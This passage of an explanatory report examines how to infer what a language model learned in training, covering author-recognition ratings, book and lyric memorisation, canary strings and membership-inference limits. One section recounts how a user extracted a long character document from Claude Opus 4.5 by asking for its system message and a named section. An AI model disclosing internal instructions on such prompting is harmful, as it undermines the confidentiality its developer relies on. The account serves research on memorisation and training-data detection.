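Opus's ratings separated the Reddit accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an *AUC* (area under the curve) of 0.89. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen account that Opus identified has a higher rating than a randomly chosen account that it didn't, with a tie counting as half. Ratings unrelated to recognition would give an AUC of 0.5, and ratings that always ranked the identified accounts higher would give 1.

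For example, suppose a model identifies three accounts, which it rated 3, 2 and 1, and fails to identify two, which it rated 2 and 0. Pairing each identified account with each unidentified one gives six pairs. The identified account has the higher rating in four pairs, the same rating in one and the lower rating in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75.

Desai and colleagues compared the ratings with a more obvious predictor, the number of times an account had posted in the same Reddit community over a year, which had an AUC of 0.78. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus still identified 17–56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the rest. But an account that posted heavily in another year, such as 2021, or elsewhere on Reddit would look inactive by this count, even if the model had learned a great deal of its writing. A fuller count might have come closer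 to the rating's AUC.

For the ICML reviews, Fable named none of the reviewers it had rated 0, and it named the right reviewer for 76% of the reviews by those it had rated 3. Desai and colleagues also looked for outside measures that predict how often Fable recognized each reviewer. The best was the number of times a reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Its rank correlation with Fable's success was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of papers and 0.11 for citations. They don't give a correlation for the rating itself, so it isn't clear how much better the rating predicts Fable's success than the Dolma count does. Dolma is only a stand-in for Fable's training data, and a search for a common name also counts other people who share it.

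The next table splits Opus's results at an average rating of 1.5.

| Texts | Correct when Opus rated the author below 1.5 | Correct when Opus rated the author 1.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.7% (1 of 135) | 56% (40 of 71) |
| Journal reviews | 2.5% (22 of 890) | 29% (161 of 547) |
| Reddit comments | 4.2% (35 of 840) | 44% (173 of 397) |
| Papers | 18% (3 of 17) | 38% (38 of 101) |

The rating was least useful for papers, partly because a paper has several authors. Desai and colleagues used the rating of the best-known author but counted any co-author's name as correct. The figures for journal reviews are low partly because a detector flagged about half of the reviews as AI-written, and models could rarely name the person behind a flagged review.

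In the Reddit row, Opus had rated the author highly for 83% of the comments it got right and 22% of those it got wrong. A high rating therefore multiplies the odds that Opus will recognize a comment by about 3.8, and a low rating divides them by about 4.6. These likelihood ratios apply to recognizing a person's writing, not to whether a given document was in the training data.

The same rating can mean different things in different models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated the author 1.5 or higher for only 85 Reddit comments, compared with 397 for Opus. It recognized 66% of those 85, but it also recognized 70 comments by people it had rated lower, which was more than half of all the comments it recognized.

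The team collected Opus's ratings of Reddit accounts through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of the API, which may also have affected the ratings. In the recognition test, Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API. If Claude Code also made Opus more cautious about its ratings, some of the low ones may not reflect ignorance.

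### Familiar names with unfamiliar writing

Desai and colleagues also asked Opus to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the community. They then gave each imitation back to Opus and asked who had written it.

| Opus's rating of the account | Opus identified the account from real comments | Accounts | Opus named the account from at least one imitation |
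|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Yes | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar | No | 219 | 4% |
| Not familiar | Yes | 31 | 16% |
| Not familiar | No | 149 | 0% |

Opus identified 43% of the accounts it rated as familiar (166 of 385) and 17% of the others (31 of 180). It therefore failed to recognize the writing of more than half the accounts it rated as familiar. This sample had a much larger share of familiar accounts than the main experiment did, so it would be a mistake to apply a likelihood ratio from these counts to Reddit in general.

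Opus rated 219 accounts as familiar but couldn't identify them from their comments, and it produced recognizable imitations of only nine of them. If it had learned how these people write and had missed the real comments only by chance, it should have produced recognizable imitations of many of them. Opus may have learned these usernames from other people's replies, or it may have rated them as familiar because they looked plausible, without having learned anything about them.

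The 31 accounts in the third row show the opposite error. Opus didn't rate them as familiar, but it must have learned their usernames somewhere, because the team had left out any comment containing a form of its author's username, and nobody could work out an exact username from an opinion about programming languages.

Opus both wrote and judged the imitations, so they may not resemble the real accounts closely enough to fool a person. It might have filled its imitation with a user's favourite subject and then recognized the subject.

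### More reasoning for slightly familiar people

Developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Desai and colleagues tested different reasoning settings on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Extra reasoning made the most difference for people the model had rated as a little familiar.

| Fable 5.2's rating of the account | Correct at the lowest setting | Correct at the highest setting |
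|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (0–0.5) | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar (0.75–1.5) | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar (1.75–2.5) | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar (2.75–3) | 88% | 89% |

Opus and Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts. Fable's large gain rests on only 19 accounts, so its size is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. A model can name well-known people without much reasoning, and reasoning can't supply a username it never learned. For people in between, reasoning can help the model recall facts it learned only weakly. So if a model gives an author a middling familiarity rating and fails to name them after little reasoning, that is poor evidence that it knows nothing about their writing.

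### Recognizing a writer from the topic

Desai and colleagues wanted to measure how often a model can name an author just by knowing who works on the subject. They took 34 papers that appeared after Opus's training data ended and that their detector judged to be written by people. They gave Opus different amounts of information about each paper and counted how often it named at least one author.

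| What Opus received | What the team asked | Papers with an author named |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

For the keywords and abstracts, the team told Opus that they weren't asking who wrote the paper and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem. Opus still named an author of more than half of the papers when given the title and abstract. Models could name most of *Conditional misalignment*'s authors in the same way.

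The full text added another 23 percentage points, or about eight papers. Some of that gain may come from writing style, but a full paper also contains methods, examples and citations that point to a particular research group. Fable named an author for 72% of the papers that cited their authors' earlier work and 42% of those that didn't. The questions also differed, and "Who wrote this?" may prompt a better guess than "Who works on this?".

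The topic helps much less in identifying the author of a review, because hundreds of people might be qualified to review any given paper. Opus named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time when given the review itself. Reviewers sometimes reveal their identity by recommending their own papers. Fable recognized 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the others.

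The models also explained their choices. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable noted that the reviewer described themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and combined British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. It named the right person and stated its confidence as 27%.

That explanation is plausible, but models don't always describe their own processing accurately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from arithmetic. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. But they found one process inside the model that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. A model's explanation of how it recognized an author may likewise be a reconstruction.

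### How a model could know what it knows

A familiarity rating could be useful only if something in the model's processing differs between names it has learned about and names it hasn't. In an early study of such signals, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they could answer a question. The models did this well on the kinds of question they had trained on, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds. Their estimates also rose, as they should, when the prompt contained relevant source material.

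However, the estimates were poorly *calibrated* on new kinds of question. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it's right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Calibration still varies a lot between current models. In the tests on recently published texts, Fable's average stated confidence was 17% and it was right 27% of the time. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's self-reports should therefore test that model first.

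Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal of recognition inside Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder* to break down the model's internal activity at the end of each name into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once.

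One feature was active almost only for known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only for unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan". The same two features separated known from unknown names in all four categories. As a negative control, Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training. The unknown-name feature was more active for these songs, and the known-name feature was less active.

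They also changed the features directly to test whether this affected the model's answers. Raising the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Raising the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name feature's influence from the weights made refusals much rarer.

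These were strong interventions, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and they had less effect on the larger Gemma model. But the features came from a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, and they still controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining produces a signal for familiar names, and that post-training then links this signal to whether the model answers.

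Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features pushes the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this reply. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

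Anthropic reports that the same failure sometimes happens without interference. If the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the name can still suppress the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. This could help explain why Opus rated so many Reddit accounts as familiar even though it couldn't recognize their writing.

Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are much older and weaker than the models Desai and colleagues tested, and the experiments on them had them answer factual questions, not rate familiarity. Opus 5.5 could plausibly draw on a similar signal when it rates a username, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

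### Another model's rating works almost as well

A model might also rate its knowledge of people accurately by estimating how famous they are, without any access to its own memory. Famous people appear more often in large collections of text, so an estimate of fame would predict how much almost any model has learned about them.

Desai and colleagues tested whether ratings carry over from one model to another. Their counts for the journal reviews can be used to compare ratings by balanced accuracy, which here is the average of a rating's accuracy on the reviews the model attributed correctly and its accuracy on the reviews the model didn't. In the table, a rating of 1.5 or higher counts as a prediction that the model will name the reviewer.

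| Model naming the reviewer | Balanced accuracy of its own rating | Balanced accuracy of the other model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79% | 78% |

Each model's ratings predicted the other model's success almost as well as its own, so the ratings must largely reflect something the two models share, such as how much text about each person is available online. The comparison doesn't include Reddit, where Opus and Argon disagreed much more about how many people they knew. Reddit ratings may reveal more about the individual model.

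Earlier work on factual questions supports the same conclusion. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether each would answer exam questions correctly. Given only the question, the two models predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. If each model had useful private information about its own knowledge, it should have predicted its own results better than the other model did.

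This doesn't contradict the experiments on internal features. A model may really have a feature that responds to known names, even if most of the names that activate it are ones any other model would also have learned. To find out what is specific to one model, a questioner would have to look at people whom two models rate differently and check whether each model's ratings predict its own performance better than the other model's.

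The questioner could also measure a model's knowledge without relying on a rating. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates how well a model knows the answer to a trivia question by asking it 20 times and calculating the share of correct answers. The same method would work for facts about an author, though it takes more effort and someone has to know the right answers.

### What a high rating says about one document

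Fable named the correct reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, although none of those reviews had ever been public. It presumably learned about the reviewers from their papers, talks and online discussions. If someone treated a correct name as evidence that the review was in the training data, the false alarm rate for these reviewers would be 76% and the likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.3.

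A familiarity rating is even less specific, because the question doesn't mention a document. Suppose a novelist has written five books and wants to know whether a company trained its model on the latest one. If the model gives her name a 3, it may have learned about her from the first four books, from reviews and interviews, or from fans quoting her work. She could get the same rating whether or not the fifth book was in the training data. If models from rival companies give similar ratings, a high rating is weak evidence of what any one of those companies collected.

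Familiarity with an author can also distort a test of one document. A model that has learned a researcher's interests and usual methods can guess more about any of their papers, including those it hasn't learned. Comparing two papers by the same author, one from well before the model's cutoff and one from after the model's release, can reduce this problem. If the model gives many correct details of the older paper and few of the newer one, its knowledge of the author alone can't explain the difference, because that knowledge is the same in both cases. However, the older paper will also have had more time to attract summaries and discussion.

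## Asking for the text itself: books, song lyrics and Claude's training document

If a model recites a long passage that it can't look up, it almost certainly trained on that passage. Interviews and reviews can teach a model about a novelist and her novel, but not the exact wording of the novel's third page. The passage may have come from the book, a pirated copy or a fan's web page, and the recitation doesn't show which.

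### Filling in a missing name

In an early version of the test, the model had to supply a single word. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) picked 100 short passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction. Every passage contained one character's name and no other names. They hid the name and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to fill it in. They called this test *name cloze*.

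In one passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator gets out her interview questions and curses someone, whose name has been removed, for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to meet. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate". The wording of such passages gives few clues to the missing name. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6% of the time, and a team member who tried the test using only the passages got none right.

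| Books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |
| Average for science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Average for bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Average for English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |

GPT-4 did best on books whose text appears often on the web. Chang and colleagues searched Google for ten-word strings from each book and compared the number of results with GPT-4's scores. The rank correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928, which are mostly out of copyright, and 0.37 for later ones.

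A model could also fill in many names without having trained on the book. In *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator interviews a businessman in place of her flatmate Kate, so a plot summary is enough to answer the example above. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the missing name is usually Alice, so the model only has to recognize the book. The researcher's score of zero rules out guessing from the passage alone, but not from knowledge of the plot.

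*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from a collection of web pages and trains a model on what remains. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in Rowling's sentences, because the web has so many articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter.

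Plot summaries may not be enough for a small model to learn the names of a book's characters. Chang and colleagues also tested BERT, an older Google model trained on Wikipedia and a collection of free online books. It scored close to zero on every book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13% right. The team found that novel in the book collection. Wikipedia also describes the plots of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, but BERT rarely named their characters correctly. GPT-4 is far larger and could have made much better use of such summaries.

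When GPT-4 gave a wrong name, it was about four times as likely to choose one from a book it had learned well as one from a book it had learned badly. This will produce a few correct answers by luck, when a character in an unfamiliar book shares a name with a famous character.

### Measuring recall of whole books

A model is far less likely to guess fifty tokens correctly than one name. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied a fifty-token test to 200 books and 14 models. Because they had the models' weights, they could calculate the probability that a model would continue a passage in the book's own words, without having to ask it for the text.

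They took a passage of 100 tokens and gave the model the first 50. They looked up the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next in the book. They then added that token to the text, looked up the probability of the following one, and continued to the end of the passage. The probability of the whole continuation is the product:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model will recite the continuation about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a continuation as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

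The next table gives the share of two novels that fell within a continuation of at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
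| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that includes both novels. Llama 3.1 70B had learned *Harry Potter* so well that Cooper and colleagues could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from the first few words of chapter one. It could recite only a fraction of a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing the model's developer, Meta, for copyright infringement. Standard text such as the copyright notice might account for that fraction.

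*Harry Potter* is the exception. When Cooper and colleagues drew passages at random from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of them. So if a model fails on one random passage from a book, the odds that the book was in its training data should fall by about 0.6%, which would lower a probability of 50% to 49.8%. Testing many passages helps, but less than one might hope, because a model that has failed on the first thousand will probably fail on the rest whether or not it trained on the book.

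A success is much more informative. As a negative control, Cooper and colleagues tested the Llama models on four books from 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation came close to the 0.1% threshold. In one of these books, a novel with about 62,000 test passages, the most probable continuation had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

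A second control used Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The team tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays, and found that it could recite four short passages, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had memorized these passages, but presumably from other sources, so its reciting them was not evidence that it had trained on the book. A questioner should therefore choose passages that appear nowhere else, though this is hard to check for a popular book.

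These experiments gave the model an opening to continue. With openings of up to 800 tokens instead of 50, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce more of each book, but it still could not reproduce large parts of most of them. The questioner also needs token probabilities and must already have the text. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers have extracted training text from commercial models too.

### Song lyrics in a Munich court

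In November 2025, a German court decided a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. The songs included "Atemlos", a hit for Helene Fischer, and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) summarizes GEMA's claim that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim when users simply asked for them.

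The court largely ruled for GEMA. According to its press release, which DW (2025) quotes, the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this storage was itself a copy under copyright law.

*Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that both sides agreed OpenAI had used the lyrics, so the judges did not have to infer it. The two sides disagreed about whether the models had memorized and reproduced the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that their weights only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court rejected both arguments and held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the training data and built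 the models, and the prompts were simple.

OpenAI's description of the weights isn't wrong, but it doesn't rule out storage. If the weights make a song's words almost certain to follow its title, they store the song for the purposes of anyone asking for it. Cooper and colleagues take the same view of memorized books. They also stress that most books in the training data aren't memorized this thoroughly, so the ruling's reasoning about nine songwriters doesn't apply to everything OpenAI trained on.

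If OpenAI had denied using the lyrics, ChatGPT's reciting them would have been good evidence that it had, but not of where it got them, because many websites print the words of popular songs. ChatGPT's answers also mixed remembered lyrics with invented ones. GEMA complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, but the court dismissed that claim.

The ruling is not final. In September 2026, the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

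### Canary strings

Many people who write tests for AI models put a *canary string*, a long random identifier that should appear nowhere else, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has one. After training, anyone can ask the model to recite the string.

A correct answer can't be luck, because a typical identifier has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, which allows more than 10³⁶ different strings. Unlike a sentence in a novel, the string also has no meaning from which a model could work out the next character.

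But a model can learn the string from a page that quotes it. The files of a benchmark often share one string, and people repeat it in papers, code repositories and online discussions about leaked tests. A model that trained on one of those discussions may recite the string without having learned any of the test questions. A model can also learn the questions without the string, if a developer deletes the string from the files before training on them.

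Test authors could reduce the first problem by putting a different string in every file and never quoting the strings elsewhere. If a model recited the string from file 212, someone could ask it about the questions in that file. However, a model will rarely learn a random string that appears only once, so a test author who uses many different strings can tell more precisely which files leaked but will miss more leaks.

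### Why proof needs a known false alarm rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that random strings solve a problem that most other tests can't. Someone who accuses a company of training on a document needs to show that the test has a low false alarm rate, which is the chance that the model would have given the same result if the company had trained it on everything except that document. Measuring this would mean retraining the model without the document, which outsiders can't do and which would be extremely expensive even for the company.

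The usual substitute is a set of documents that the model can't have learned, such as news articles from after its cutoff. But these describe new events and may have a different style, so the older article may look more familiar even if the model never trained on it. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces these differences, but the company may have last crawled that newspaper a year earlier. Then neither group was in the training data, and the test will miss the older articles that were.

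Another substitute is an unpublished draft. If a model assigns a much higher probability to the published version of an article than to the draft, it may have trained on the published version or on other pages that quote or discuss the article, as in the Harry Potter example. The draft is not a fair comparison because publishing an article adds such pages to the web.

A random string avoids this because its owner knows exactly how it was chosen. Suppose a newspaper makes a list of *N* random numbers, picks one by lottery and hides it in the code of a web page, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. Later, the newspaper checks how probable the model finds each number on the list. If the model learned nothing from that page, the published number is no more likely than any other to be near the top. The chance that it is among the top *k* is therefore:

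false alarm rate ≤ *k* / *N*

If the list has 100,000 numbers and the published one is among the top ten, the false alarm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the model or its other training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving each article a random nine-digit number, which allows a billion possibilities.

The method requires access to the model's probabilities, or at least a model that can recite the number. It also has to be in place before publication, so it can't help a novelist whose book came out in 2010. If another site copies the whole page, including its code, the model may have learned the number from that copy. The newspaper would still have shown that the company trained on a copy of its page, which may be all it wants to prove.

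Watermarks work in a similar way but spread the random signal through the text. A program splits the vocabulary into two lists at random and writes text that uses words from one list slightly more often. A model that trains on enough of this text will also use those words more often. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment that detected the signal when 5% of the training text had a watermark. No single author's work makes up close to 5% of a large model's training data.

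Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim recitals of already public text as proof that a model was trained on it. They estimate the false alarm rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Anyone who tries enough prompts will eventually get a short match, and some prompts have only one plausible continuation. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" shows nothing about a model's training data, and neither does repeating a string from the prompt.

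The formula treats all plausible continuations as equally likely, but models give common phrases higher probability. The four books from 2025 support the conclusion better, because Cooper and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to text they had not learned.

### A long document from Claude Opus 4.5

In all of these tests, the questioner could compare the answer with the original text. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a document about its own character, but he had no original to compare it with.

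On the day of the model's release, Weiss asked it for its system message, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. Some answers mentioned a section called "soul_overview". When he asked for that section, the model produced a long text about how Claude should behave and why. The version he eventually recovered was about 14,000 tokens long.

Weiss knew that this could be made up, because recent Claude models had often invented parts of their system messages. Willison (2025) quotes him in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* as saying that he regenerated the answer ten times and found only one difference, a missing remark in parentheses. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* adds that Reddit users obtained snippets with the same wording.

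Agreement between answers is much better evidence for a long text than for a short one. GPT-4 could attribute an invented textbook to the same two authors three times in a row because the title suggested them, but no title suggests a thousand particular words in order. Even if a model gave each token of an invented text a 99% chance, it would repeat a given 1,000-token passage exactly only about once in 23,000 attempts. To do so half the time, it would need an average of about 99.93% per token. Models rarely reach that level unless they are reciting or copying.

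The main alternative explanation was that Opus 4.5 copied the text rather than learned it in training. If a hidden system message had contained the document, the answers would have been just as consistent. Anthropic publishes its system messages, and the one for Opus 4.5 is far shorter than 14,000 tokens, so a hidden copy is unlikely if the published message is complete. A regenerated answer follows the same conversation as the original, so the model could also have copied any part of the document that already appeared there. Fresh conversations, like those of the Reddit users, are a better check, as long as the users didn't paste in parts of the text.

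Some services also let users turn off the randomness in a model's answers. Even an invented text will then come out nearly the same every time, so the questioner should leave the randomness on.

Weiss's method may have made the full text he recovered look more certain than it was. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, he ran several copies of the model and had them reconstruct the document together. If he kept the wording most copies agreed on, the result would hide differences between individual answers. This could smooth over small errors, but it couldn't produce agreement on long passages the model had not learned.

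Weiss also found that an older model, Claude Opus 4, could not reproduce the document. This negative control suggests that the text was not just what any Claude model would write when asked for such a document.

Willison waited to write about the document until Anthropic confirmed it. Amanda Askell, who led the work on it, said that the recovered text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on that document. She added that the recovered versions were not always accurate but most were "pretty faithful".

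### The recovered text and the published one

In January 2026, Anthropic published a later version of the document as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It restates much of the recovered text in different words.

| Recovered from Opus 4.5 | Published in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission is to "develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | Its mission is to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
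| "This isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet" | "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's a calculated bet" |
| "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |
| "lacks the skills to translate good values" | "lack the wisdom to translate good values" |

Other parts match exactly. Both versions explain the bet by arguing, in the same 32 words, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be among the leaders. The matching passage, which includes a parenthetical reference to another Anthropic document, is too long for a model to have guessed.

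The differences don't show how accurately Opus remembered the document, because Anthropic had revised it in the meantime. "Skills" may have been the original word or the model's mistake. The recovered text also says, ungrammatically, that "a model" has limited knowledge of "themselves". The published version has "models", so the error could have been in Anthropic's draft, or Opus could have introduced it. Only the version Anthropic used in training would settle such questions.

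The lengths are equally hard to compare. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the published document has more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many as the recovered one. Two Anthropic employees who shared Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* on a forum wrote that it contained almost all of the earlier content and many additions. Most of the extra text is therefore probably new, rather than text Opus failed to recall.

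### When Claude learned the document

No one could tell from the recital at which stage of training Opus had learned the document, because every stage adjusts the same weights. An outsider might have guessed that the document had leaked onto the web and entered the pretraining data.

Askell's statement points to a different stage. She wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude on the document "including in SL", meaning supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples of text they want it to produce. In an assistant like Claude, this usually happens during post-training. The word "including" allows for other stages, and Anthropic later explained that it uses the constitution at several stages of training.

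Anthropic also has Claude write synthetic training data from the constitution, some of it meant to help later models learn the document. If Anthropic did the same with the earlier version, Opus may have learned some of the wording from texts that quoted it. In later experiments, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents in the style of pretraining data, including some that discuss who Claude is. Developers can therefore use such documents after pretraining, which makes it even harder to infer from a model's answers at which stage of training it learned a text.

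Whichever training stage included the text, Opus probably processed it many times, since models seldom learn 14,000 tokens almost word for word from a single pass. The document is therefore a poor guide to how much models memorize from ordinary training data. Anthropic wanted Claude to learn it, whereas a typical conference paper appears in training once or a few times, and nobody checks whether the model can recite it.

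## Experiments where the training documents are known

Anthropic confirmed that Claude Opus 4.5 was trained on the document about its character, but outsiders don't know how often the model processed it or how many other texts quoted it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models on documents they wrote themselves, or by studying models whose training data anyone can search. They can then compare a model's answers with its training data.

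### Searching a model's training data

The small nanochat models were pretrained only on a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) sorted 14,180 short-answer questions by whether the answer appears in that collection. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching pages and kept those that contained the answer. Another model then checked whether each remaining page answered the question, since a page can mention Rihanna without identifying her as the subject of a Justin Bieber song. About two-thirds of the questions had a page that passed this check.

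The table shows how often a nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights answered correctly from memory.

| Source of the questions | Answer found in the training data | Answer not found | Likelihood ratio of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 19.6% | 0.8% | about 25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 11.4% | 1.5% | about 8 |

A right answer is good evidence that the training data contained the fact, because most of the answers are names, dates and terms, which are much harder to guess than the direction of a study's result. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact was missing. The model missed at least 80% of the answers that were in its data, so a wrong answer lowers the odds that the data contained the fact by only a tenth to a fifth.

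These ratios apply to facts rather than individual documents, since dozens of pages may give the same answer. They are also a little too high if the facts missing from the training data were harder. When Gu and colleagues gave the model the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, it got 67% of the questions right if the answer was also in its training data and 55% if it wasn't. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that stored knowledge helps even when the answer is in the prompt. The questions whose answers were in the training data may instead have been easier, but a difference of that size would explain little of the eightfold gap in the table.

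Gu and colleagues found that accuracy from memory was more than twice as high for answers they located on more than 50 pages as for those they located on one to five. Common facts may also be easier for other reasons, so a stronger test is to change the training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents relevant to particular facts. The additions consistently helped models learn the facts, and the removals hindered learning. But models still failed to learn some facts after the additions and learned others despite the removals.

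The smallest nanochat models, with about 560 million weights, answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models are too small to memorize the facts. But the models got only about 2% right even when the prompt included a training passage with the answer, so they may just have been bad at answering questions.

### Biographies a model could recite but not answer questions about

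A larger model can also store a sentence but fail to answer a simple question about it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) demonstrated this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, chosen at random so that no model could guess most of them. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies, such as one of Anya Briar Forger, who studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

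The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a model from scratch on everyone's biography.
2. Train it further on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learns what a question is.
3. Ask it the same kinds of question about the other half.

After step 1, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. After step 2, it could also answer the practice questions. But it got only 9.7% of the questions in step 3 right. It did best on birth dates, getting 33% right, because the date always came straight after the name. A larger model that had processed each biography 1,350 times also failed.

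Allen-Zhu and Li then changed how the biographies presented the same facts.

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers in step 3 |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording but the same order of facts | 41% |
| Five with the same wording but the facts in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, they stopped the model at various points in a biography and tested whether a simple classifier could read the person's employer from the model's internal activity. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text rather than to the person, and a question supplies the name but not the rest of that text. When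 the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could identify the employer almost as soon as the person's name appeared.

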